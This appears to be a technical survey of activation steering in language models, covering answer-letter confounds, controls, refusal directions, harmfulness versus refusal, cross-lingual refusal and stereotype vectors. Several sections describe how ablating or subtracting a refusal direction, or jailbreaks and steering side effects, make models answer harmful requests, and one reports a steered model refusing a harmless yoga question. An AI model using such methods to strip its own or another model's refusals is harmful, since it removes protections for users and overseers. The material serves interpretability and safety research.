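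| Depth in the model | Effect on the old letters | Letter effect minus meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Meaning has the larger effect halfway through the models' layers. The main results come from about 75% of the way through, whereas Panickssery and colleagues steered the smaller Llama 2 at layer 13 of 32, about 40% of the way through. The figures in the first table may therefore overstate the problem for vectors from the layers where researchers usually steer.

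Recording the activations earlier in the prompt, before the question and options, reduced the letter effect by 98.3%. But the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and the resulting vector hardly changed the answers, so this does not solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues also looked for the part of the vector that produces the letter effect. For many prompts, they calculated which small change to the activation would most increase the model's preference for one letter over another, and summarised these changes in 4 to 16 directions per model. The part of the vector along these directions accounts for 15.4% of its squared length but produces 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produces 1.0%.

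This split is partly expected. Gao and colleagues chose the directions because they move the letters, so the rest of the vector can hardly move them, whatever else it contains. The 15.4% is more informative, because a random vector would typically have less than 0.5% of its squared length in so few directions. So is the fact that this component pushes towards the old letters rather than the new meanings. But a test scored by letters can't show whether the other 84.6% carries the concept.

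Balancing the letters, which follows from the algebra of nuisances, helped. Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six labellings and rescaled the result to the original length. Meaning then had a larger effect than letters in every model except Mistral, where the effect of letters was still slightly larger. Under the original labelling, the balanced vector had a much smaller effect than the original vector (1.26 against 4.62), but it had a larger effect when the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" (3.91 against 2.85).

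### Where meaning comes first

The same test gave mixed results on MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Under every relabelling, letters had a larger effect than meaning in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, and a smaller one in Qwen. Qwen was usually also the most accurate on this task, so a model that understands the question better may give a vector that carries more of the meaning. But Gemma was more accurate than Llama and Mistral, and it had the largest letter effect relative to meaning.

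On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are "bad", "ok" and "good", meaning had the larger average effect under all five relabellings. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the outcome depends on the task. The outcome may instead depend on the layer, because for this dataset they steered three of the four models near the middle layer, and meaning also had the larger effect there on NormBank. Running both datasets at the same layers would settle this.

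### The original vectors in free text

Gao and colleagues also rebuilt three of the original CAA vectors for Llama 2 Chat. Swapping A and B in the test left the hallucination and refusal vectors with 94% to 110% of their original effect, so these vectors don't depend on the letters the way the NormBank vectors do.

They then had the models answer open-ended questions at coefficients from -2 to 2. Three judge models rated the 918 answers from 0 to 10, and their ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180.

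| Behaviour | Multiple choice, change in log odds (13B, 7B) | Free text, change in rating (13B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3.81, 2.82 | 2.72, 0.29 |
| Refusal | 3.76, 2.80 | 0.10, −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | −0.66, −0.29 | 0.49, 1.74 |

As in the original tests, the refusal vector changes multiple-choice answers but has no detectable effect in free text, this time even with the coefficient doubled. The swap test rules out the answer letters as the explanation. The vector may instead carry something that matters only when the options are shown, such as a preference for the more cautious of two texts. The sycophancy vector again shows the opposite pattern, so a researcher who tested it only with multiple choice would have discarded a vector that works in conversation, at least in the 7B model.

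### Answers the model already prefers

A vector's effect can also depend on what the model would have answered without it. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) computed vectors pointing from wrong to correct answers on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They added these vectors to Gemma 3 4B and sorted the questions by the answer the model had preferred before steering. The same vector favoured whichever answer the model had already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

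Yu and colleagues conclude that such vectors represent how probable the model finds an answer, not whether the answer is correct, safe or unbiased. In a second experiment that supports this, they trained classifiers only on pairs of wrong answers to science questions, to tell which answer the model found more probable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier then picked the correct answer to 78% of new questions, compared with 50% for choosing the answer whose words the model found most probable on average. The classifier can't have learned correctness, because it saw no correct answers in training, but capable models usually find correct answers more probable.

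The steering result comes from one small model, so it may not hold for others. If it does, it could explain some of the cases where steering backfires. It would also be a serious problem for reducing bias, because a vector meant to favour unbiased answers would strengthen a stereotype on the questions where the model already leaned towards it.

### Planting a nuisance on purpose

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer what contaminated the vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) added the contamination themselves. They took ten concepts from AxBench and sorted the example texts into five topics. For each concept, they built one vector from texts with the natural mix of topics and another from the same number of texts, about 90% of them on a single topic. Each vector was the difference between the mean of the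 concept's examples and the average of all the concepts, a slightly different method from CAA.

The skewed vectors had an average cosine of 0.85 with the direction of the planted topic, so the topic accounted for about 72% of their squared length. The AxBench steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the topic component from the skewed vectors, the score rose to 0.583. This is strong evidence that the topic caused the drop and that the vectors still contained the concept.

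Researchers can subtract the topic only if they know its direction, and they usually don't. Xenos and colleagues propose a filter that keeps the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts. The filtered vectors had a cosine of only 0.07 with the planted topic and scored 0.543, although the filter was given no information about topics. The filter works because the other concepts' examples also vary by topic. It would not remove an irrelevant feature found only in the target's examples, such as a "Yes" at the start of corrigible answers when no other set has that pattern. The experiment doesn't show how contaminated ordinary vectors are, because Xenos and colleagues chose the size of the imbalance.

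### What a model says of itself and what it does

A vector for a disposition, such as a taste for risk, should change both how a model describes itself and how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and risks losing it. They measured self-description with two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks.

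They built vectors in nine ways from four kinds of source. The table shows the median effect in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. They counted an effect as real if it was above 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
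| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles changed self-description in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not change behaviour in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour but not self-description. Raising the steering strength didn't change this pattern.

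Only the instruction vectors reached both, but their effect on behaviour came mostly from words about quantity. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such surface cues, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, too little to exceed the threshold. The own-choice vectors kept 74%, but only 7% when applied to the other game, so they don't represent a general preference for risk either.

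The vectors that change behaviour are nearly perpendicular to those that change self-description. That alone would be weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier about angles. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the components that one group shared with the other, 92% to 102% of the effects remained on average. They also combined a vector from each group with opposite signs. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, depending on the model, the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risk, or the reverse. These percentages are based only on the direction of the two changes, so some of the changes may be small.

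An auditor who steered a model towards caution and checked the result with a questionnaire could therefore be badly misled. The study covers one disposition and single decisions in simple games, so the gap may be smaller for other traits or longer tasks.

### Four controls for a claim about a concept

A vector can score high in the format used to build it and still fail in all these ways. Supporting the claim that it carries a concept requires at least four controls.

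| Control | How a failure shows | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | They change the score about as much as the real vector | Any disturbance of that size would do |
| Relabelled answers | The effect stays with the old letter while the intended answer gains little or loses | The vector carries the answer code |
| Free text | Multiple-choice scores change but ratings of written answers don't | The effect depends on seeing the options |
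| A second task that involves the same concept | The effect disappears, or self-description changes without behaviour | The vector is specific to one task or one kind of output |

Random vectors are the easiest control to pass, because most directions barely affect the answers. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a harder control, which builds vectors from the same contrast pairs but randomly flips the signs of the differences. In tests on a Qwen and a DeepSeek model, roughly 18% to 79% of these control vectors did at least as well as the CAA vector, depending on the model and the measure. Some of them still pointed partly along the CAA vector, which makes the comparison stricter. Raj's similar control had almost no effect on average, so we can't assume in advance that a steering vector will pass or fail this kind of test.

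Vectors for other tasks are also a useful comparison. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that a Llama model responded selectively to a vector for translating into Spanish. A Qwen model steered to put verbs into the past tense also responded to several other non-random vectors of the same length. The successful vectors were 26 times (Llama) and 77 times (Qwen) as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations with and without the task, and they had little effect when scaled down to that natural length. Passing the random control therefore doesn't show that steering recreates the state in which the model normally performs the task.

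The second task has to avoid any pattern in the first that could explain the vector's results. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a vector computed from a model's successes and failures at logical inference. If the model fails mostly on questions whose answer is "contradiction", the vector mainly captures a preference for answering "entailment". The vector would appear to work equally well on any new task with the same imbalance, so the second task needs a different imbalance, or equal numbers of successes and failures for each answer.

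## Removing a direction: refusal and harmfulness

Adding a vector shows that a model responds to it, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. Removing the direction tests this reliance. The two tests can give different results. For example, two models might each have two features, A and B, that influence refusal.

| How the model decides | Adding A to a request with neither feature | Removing A from a request with both |
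|---|---|---|
| It refuses if either feature is present | It starts refusing | It still refuses |
| It refuses only if both are present | It still answers | It stops refusing |

A direction is sufficient for refusal if adding it makes the model refuse, and necessary if removing it stops the model from refusing. Researchers have run both tests more thoroughly on refusal than on any other behaviour.

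### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model's refusal direction is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests.

To test whether this direction was necessary for refusal, they ablated it throughout each model and presented 100 harmful requests. They recorded whether each answer contained a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Because an answer without such a phrase may still be incoherent or harmless, they also used a classifier to judge whether the content was unsafe. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers.

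To test whether the vector was enough to cause refusal, the researchers added it while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The "single direction" claim is that one dimension out of thousands passes both tests in each model. Other directions might also pass, and this one might represent more than refusal. The yoga answer illustrates the second possibility. The model may have come to represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have started a refusal and then generated a reason for it, much as Llama 2 generated a justification for whichever answer letter researchers gave it.

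The models refused nearly all the harmful requests used to compute the direction and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The difference in means therefore contains both harmfulness and refusal, and these requests can't be used to separate the two.

### Why the reference point matters

Because a component of zero along the refusal direction need not mean that refusal is absent, Marshall and colleagues measure refusal from the average activation on harmless requests:

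r(h) = (h − h₀)·v / ‖v‖²

Here h₀ is that average and v is the refusal vector. The result is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average. This makes refusal an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

In the three-coordinate example, where the harmless average is 3 and the harmful average is 5, ablation gives an r of −1.5. The activation is then 3 below the harmless average, which is more than the distance of 2 between the averages.

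This makes it harder to test whether refusal requires the direction. If refusals stop after ablation, refusal may require the direction, or ablation may have suppressed refusal more strongly than any harmless request would. Setting r to 0 avoids much of this ambiguity because it puts the component at its usual level for harmless requests.

Marshall and colleagues applied this affine edit to ten models. In Llama 3 8B, it brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests much closer together than adding the vector did. But control was imperfect, and no method worked well on some models. They suggest that the vectors may be flawed, or that removing a direction doesn't fully erase refusal. A more sophisticated linear erasure method did not help.

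The model that produced gibberish after ablation was a recurrent network, which reads text through a running state instead of attention. Ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, as its activations showed, but not in Llama 2.

### Cones and independent directions

A model can have more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for these directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They looked for directions that make refusal more likely as more of the direction is added, and whose removal stops refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

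They found whole cones of such directions. A concept cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ

in which the vectors b are perpendicular to one another and no coefficient λ is negative. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension, perhaps because their activations have more room for distinct directions.

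A model can have a cone of refusal directions but only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a later layer adds the first two coordinates, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 1.5. A harmful request gives (1, 1, 0) and a harmless one gives (0, 0, 0). Removing either coordinate from the harmful request lowers the total to 1, so the model no longer refuses. Adding 2 to either coordinate of the harmless request makes it refuse. Every direction between the two coordinates has the same effects when removed or added, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the model uses only one sum and one threshold. As with steering vectors in general, we can't identify a unique direction from the behaviour.

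Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether removing one direction changes how strongly the model expresses another. Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that point in the model, but a later layer may compute one from the other. For example, if a layer copies the first coordinate into the second, removing the first also weakens the second from that layer on. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either the difference in means or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

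They call two directions representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer studied. When they searched for directions that met this condition, they still found several that affected refusal more than random directions did. Each additional direction tended to have a weaker effect, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together increased the effect. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not. These independent directions are better evidence than the cones that refusal involves several mechanisms.

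Hewitt's question about natural states applies to these directions because they come from optimisation, so ordinary text may never make the model use them. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that optimised text can reduce the activity along one of the independent directions, but this doesn't show that ordinary text can affect it. They also trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

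The difference in means contains more than refusal requires, as shown by comparing it with a refusal direction optimised with a penalty on side effects. Removing the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the optimised direction lowered the score only to 56.7.

### How refusal passes through the model

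Two 2026 studies trace refusal through a model's components. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues asked which components write the refusal direction into the residual stream, treating each layer's attention mechanism and feed-forward network as separate components.

In four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters, removing the direction from the outputs of 28% to 48% of the relevant parts had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. Removing it instead from all the other parts had almost no effect in two of the models but some effect in the other two, so those two appear to write refusal more redundantly.

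Siu and colleagues also report that about half of the coordinates account for most of the refusal direction, and infer that refusal lies partly along the model's coordinate axes. The count is weak evidence for this, because a random direction would give a similar one. They kept the largest coordinates until these held 95% of the vector's squared length, which took 51% to 54% of the coordinates. A random direction would need about 55%. In a control, randomly rotated versions of the refusal direction had almost no effect, but a random rotation produces a different direction, which would probably have little effect whether or not refusal lies along the axes.

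*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) examines which parts of a model respond when a researcher adds or subtracts a refusal vector. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about 10% of the connections between later parts were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect, while the remaining connections reproduced almost none.

An attention head selects which token positions to read and determines what information to carry from them. The refusal vector's effect depended little on this selection. When Cheng and colleagues fixed every head's selection at its unsteered values, the vector lost about 9% of its effect on average. When they fixed the carried information instead, the vector lost 64%.

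Cheng and colleagues also compared three refusal vectors, made by different methods, in two of the models. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections they used overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections identified for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. Dissimilar vectors can therefore change refusal by the same route, as in the example with one sum and one threshold. This doesn't contradict the evidence for independent directions, because nobody chose these three vectors to be independent. The study tested only refusal, and only one layer in each model, so other behaviours may work differently.

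### Recognising harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent harm separately from refusal by using cases where a model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model answered lay near those it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request, activations grouped by the model's response. There, the harmful requests that the model answered lay near the harmless ones it answered.

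At the earlier position, the activations for refused harmless requests tended to lie closer to those for other harmless requests than to those for harmful ones. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the activations there reflect only alarming words. Such words often cause mistaken refusals, so if the activations had grouped by vocabulary, many of the refused harmless requests should have been closer to the harmful ones.

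Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to their conference slides. A low cosine similarity is weak evidence that the concepts are distinct, particularly when the vectors come from different token positions. Adding either vector also made the models refuse harmless requests, so that experiment couldn't distinguish the two concepts.

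They therefore designed a test in which the model would use different words to recognise harm and to refuse. The model reads a request, is then asked whether the request could cause harm, and must reply "Certainly" or "No". The table gives two of their examples.

| Request | Without steering | Changing the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
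| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Changing the harmfulness direction reverses the model's answer to both requests. Adding the refusal direction produces "No" even for the bomb request. If this direction mainly made requests seem more harmful, the reply should have stayed "Certainly".

The test gives less evidence about what the refusal direction does represent. A model that says "No" is still answering the question, which a model that refused would decline to do. A reader raised this objection on the forum LessWrong, under the researchers' post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers replied that the direction may act in a shallow way, by eliciting words associated with refusal, and that it would be worth studying whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

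The cake example has a related weakness. If the refusal direction makes the model more likely to answer "No", this could hide a change in its judgement of the cake. The researchers could avoid the problem by using neutral answer codes, such as X for harmful and Y for harmless, and repeating the test with the codes swapped.

The distinction matters most when a model answers a harmful request. Its activations can show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but didn't refuse. In the second case, teaching the model more about harm may not help. Zhao and colleagues found examples of the second case among jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal reading, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for some of them.

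A monitor could use the harmfulness reading to catch such prompts. In Qwen2, a monitor of this kind correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The reading also changed little after finetuning that taught the model to accept harmful requests. However, the researchers' post reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk more than refusal directions do, so the reading may not reflect a single concept of harm.

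*HARC* (2026) also reports that models encode harmfulness and refusal as separable directions. Its finetuning method, which couples the two, improved safety without reducing general capabilities. That result fits the view that some safety failures come from a weak link between recognising harm and refusing.

### Refusal in other languages

If the refusal direction doesn't depend on language, a vector computed in one language should work in another. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) tested this with requests in 14 languages. Removing the English direction stopped most refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The models were still easier to jailbreak in languages other than English, where their activations often separated harmful from harmless requests less cleanly.

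Yoruba was the only language in that study that was clearly low-resource, meaning it has little text and few tools for training models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova added the English refusal vector. The separation score measures how distinct the activations for harmful and harmless requests are, with a maximum of 1.

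| Language | Compliance without steering | Compliance with the English vector | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |

In English, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests without steering, and the separation score was 0.356. The English vector restored refusal almost completely in Belarusian, but only partly in the two languages where the model rarely refused without steering.

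Vectors computed in Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably control refusal in any of the four languages. Removing a refusal direction should raise compliance with harmful requests, but removing the Bashkir direction lowered it from 88% to 72% for requests in Bashkir.

The Bashkir vector's failure to control refusal suggests that a refusal component produces much of the English direction's effect. The model answers most harmful requests in Bashkir, so comparing harmful with harmless requests there mostly compares answered requests with other answered requests. The difference in means can still contain harmfulness, but it should contain little refusal. This evidence is limited because, given the poor separation in Bashkir, the vector could be mostly noise.

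A model may still represent harm when separation is poor. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that when the model didn't refuse in lower-resource languages, simple classifiers could often detect harm in its activations. Detection was much worse for the languages with the least training data.

### When other vectors overlap with refusal

Steering for an apparently unrelated behaviour can also change how often a model refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used contrastive activation addition to steer behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and claims of self-awareness in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It tested the models on 100 harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreaks. Steering raised the share of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on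 the behaviour and the model.

Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically below 15 points. It was hard to guess from a behaviour's name whether steering towards it would make the models more or less safe. Steering towards sycophancy generally made them less safe, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them more resistant to attack.

The geometry of the vectors offers an explanation. Adding a vector v with coefficient α changes every activation's projection onto the refusal direction by

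α‖v‖cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.2, for example, lowers the projection by 2 at a coefficient of 1. The researcher is then partly subtracting refusal while steering for something else. This could also explain why jailbreaks enlarge the effect. If a jailbreak has already brought a request close to the point where the model stops refusing, a small further push can tip it over.

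The cosines fit this account. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in its effect on safety under one type of jailbreak. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no clear relationship. The Qwen models also refused more harmless requests when steered with a vector that pointed partly along the refusal direction, and fewer when the vector pointed partly against it.

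Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from each steering vector before adding it. This reduced the average change in safety by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The overlap therefore directly causes only a modest part of the change in safety, although it predicts that change well.

They suggest that the vectors may also overlap with other refusal directions, such as those in the cones, or that later layers may recreate the refusal component after its removal. Another possibility is that the vectors contain a simpler feature that affects refusal, such as a push towards "Yes" that later layers turn into compliance.

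Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether a steering vector can keep its intended effect without making the model less safe. They used an optimiser to find one direction to remove from each vector. The removal was meant to restore refusals of harmful requests while preserving the intended behaviour and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three behaviours and seven test conditions, most of them jailbreaks.

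| Condition | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction from the steering vectors eliminated nearly all of the side effect, while removing the standard refusal direction usually helped much less. The edited vectors' intended effect averaged 105% of its original size in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama 8B. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed, and refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by at most about 4 percentage points.

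Li and Kasneci conclude that the vectors contain a separable component that damages safety. Their result shows that a vector can keep its intended effect while doing little damage to safety. It doesn't show that the original vector contained such a component, because removing a direction can also add a component that wasn't there before. Suppose the first coordinate carries the intended behaviour and the second carries refusal. The vector (2, 0) has no refusal component, but removing its component along (1, −1) turns it into (1, 1), which pushes towards refusal.

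Some of the improvement may come from this kind of push, since both Qwen models gave fewer unsafe answers with the edited vectors than without any steering. The push can be large. In a further test on Llama 8B, Li and Kasneci no longer required the optimiser to preserve the intended behaviour or avoid false refusals. Removing the direction it found then raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 percentage points and reversed the vector's intended effect.

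## Comparing stereotype vectors with one another and with refusal

Overlap with refusal also complicates the study of social bias. A vector computed from stereotyped answers may push the model towards or away from refusing, as well as capturing what it encodes about stereotypes. Some researchers compared vectors for gender, race and religion and concluded that models group different kinds of bias together. That conclusion may not follow if the vectors are similar because they share a component related to refusal.

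### Four meanings of "bias representation"

Researchers use "bias representation" for at least four things. Suppose a model reads about a woman who is applying for a loan.

A demographic attribute is information about who someone is, such as the fact that an applicant is a woman. Encoding it isn't unfair in itself, and a model needs it to choose the right pronoun. An association links a group to a trait, which leads the model to predict that the applicant is a nurse rather than an engineer. Recognition is the ability to tell that a statement is a stereotype, which a model needs to object to one. A disposition to decide unfairly would make the model reject her application but accept the same one from a man.

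A model can have one of these without the others. It might recognise every stereotype in a quiz and still turn down more women. Conversely, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) point out in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that biased representations don't necessarily lead to unfair outcomes. Each meaning also requires a different comparison of texts.

| What the vector should capture | Texts to compare |
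|---|---|
| Demographic attribute | The same text about a woman and about a man |
| Association | A stereotyped trait and its opposite, each applied to the stereotyped group and to another group |
| Recognition | A stereotype and an equally unpleasant remark that isn't a stereotype |
| Disposition to decide unfairly | Cases where group membership changes the model's decision and cases where it doesn't |

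Many stereotype vectors come from StereoSet, a crowdsourced dataset about gender, race, religion and professions. In an example from *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), a sentence beginning "The Hispanic is usually" ends with "dirty" (the stereotype), "clean" (the anti-stereotype) or "paper" (unrelated). The first two versions are about the same group, as *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) notes of StereoSet's single-sentence examples. The demographic attribute therefore cancels when researchers subtract the model's activations for one version from those for the other.

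The trait doesn't cancel. If h(group, trait) is the activation for a sentence, a StereoSet pair gives

h(A, dirty) − h(A, clean)

which includes the general difference between dirty and clean things. Isolating the association would require subtracting the same difference for another group:

[h(A, dirty) − h(A, clean)] − [h(B, dirty) − h(B, clean)]

Averaging over many pairs removes what is specific to each trait but keeps what the stereotyped traits have in common. If most of them are insulting, the vector partly represents insult. It may also represent recognition of stereotypes, since only one sentence in each pair is a stereotype. When researchers turn the pairs into multiple-choice questions, they write the answer as if the model had picked one of the sentences, so the vector may represent endorsement too. Endorsement is closer to a disposition, but picking a sentence is a different task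 from deciding someone's loan application.

The data are also noisy. *CrowS-Pairs* reports that 62% of sampled StereoSet examples passed a check by crowdworkers, compared with 80% of those from its own dataset. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports considerable noise in both datasets. Some stereotypes in StereoSet are harmless, such as the idea that Norway is cold, so a vector built from the dataset averages over offensive and harmless examples.

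### Stereotype vectors in Llama 2

Lu and Panickssery (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, used contrastive activation addition to compute separate vectors for gender, race and religion. Their data came from StereoSet and from gender examples that they wrote and extended with GPT-4, all formatted as questions with answers A and B. In a two-dimensional plot that places similar activations close together, stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers separated fairly well, especially for gender and race.

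Lu and Panickssery tested the vectors on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat with seven unfinished sentences. One was "The woman worked as a", and the others began with a man, a White man, a Black man, a Christian man, a Muslim man and a Jewish man. Without steering, the model gave stereotyped answers to the two gender prompts and refused the other five. With the stereotype vectors added, it refused all seven, even with larger coefficients, although the researchers had expected more biased text. Steering produced biased text only when they also suppressed refusal.

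Suppressing refusal alone led to generic answers such as "doctor, lawyer, or engineer", so the stereotype vectors contributed something. But their contribution doesn't look much like a set of associations between groups and jobs. With the gender vector, both the man and the woman were doctors. With the race vector, the White man and the Black man were both teachers at a local elementary school, and the text about the Black man also mentioned racism at the school. A vector for the topic of racism, or for offensive content in general, would explain these answers better than one that links each race to different jobs.

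The race vector also affected answers about religion. With it, the model described the Muslim man as a terrorist, whereas with the religion vector it described him as "a lawyer, doctor, or engineer". Lu and Panickssery suggest that the race vector worked best because it came from the most examples. StereoSet does have far fewer examples on religion than on race. *Dialz* (2025), a steering toolkit, builds its StereoSet vectors from 500 pairs for race, 242 for gender and 78 for religion.

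The evidence that the race vector also transfers to gender is weak. When steered with it, the model made the woman a teacher and the man a software engineer, but it already gave stereotyped answers to these prompts without steering.

Finally, Lu and Panickssery compared the vectors' directions. In the chat model, the gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which was fairly stable across layers. In the base model, the similarity was lower and tended to fall in later layers. Race with religion and gender with religion showed the same pattern. Lu and Panickssery infer that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of safety training that rewards answers people prefer, makes the model associate different kinds of bias more closely. They suggest that the model may lose its "nuanced understanding" of each and treat them all as topics to refuse.

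### What a cosine of 0.8 can mean

A high cosine doesn't require the model to have merged anything. Suppose the gender and race vectors share a component of length 2, and each also has a component of its own, of length 1, perpendicular to everything else:

gender = (2, 1, 0)  race = (2, 0, 1)

Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. The first coordinate could stand for "this is an unacceptable answer", which applies to both racist and sexist answers. The model would still represent gender and race completely separately in the other two coordinates.

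The rise in cosine from the base model to the chat model is just as ambiguous. If each vector has a shared component of length c and an individual component of length d, the cosine is c²/(c² + d²), which rises if c grows or d shrinks.

| Model | Shared length | Individual length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After, if training strengthens the shared part | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
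| After, if training weakens the individual parts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the last row fits the idea that the model lost some of its ability to distinguish kinds of bias. In the row above it, the model has learned to mark every kind of bias as unacceptable without losing that ability. The two cases differ in the vectors' lengths, but Lu and Panickssery report only cosines, which do not depend on length.

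The shared part may represent the answer letter rather than bias, since Lu and Panickssery don't say whether they balanced A and B. This could also explain the difference between the models, if the chat model represents the chosen letter more strongly than the base model does.

Sampling noise is another possible cause, because it makes vectors look less similar than they are. Suppose researchers computed each vector twice from separate sets of examples, and let r be the cosine between the two versions. The measured cosine between the gender and race vectors would then be roughly the true cosine times √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the values of r for gender and race. If the true cosine were 0.84 in both models, and r were 0.6 for both vectors in the base model and 0.95 for both in the chat model, the measured cosines would be about 0.50 and 0.80. In that case, safety training would have made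 the activations less noisy without changing how the biases relate.

Cyberey and colleagues computed two vectors for race in each of four models. One came from texts in two American dialects, and the other from texts that people wrote from the perspective of a particular racial identity. The cosines between the two were 0.84, 0.70 and 0.68 in three models, and 0.58 in the fourth, where the vectors came from different layers. So two vectors for the same attribute can be less alike than the gender and race vectors in Llama 2. The models and method differed from those in the Llama 2 comparison, but the result suggests that the choice of texts can affect a cosine as much as the choice of concept.

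### Why vectors that point away from refusal might cause it

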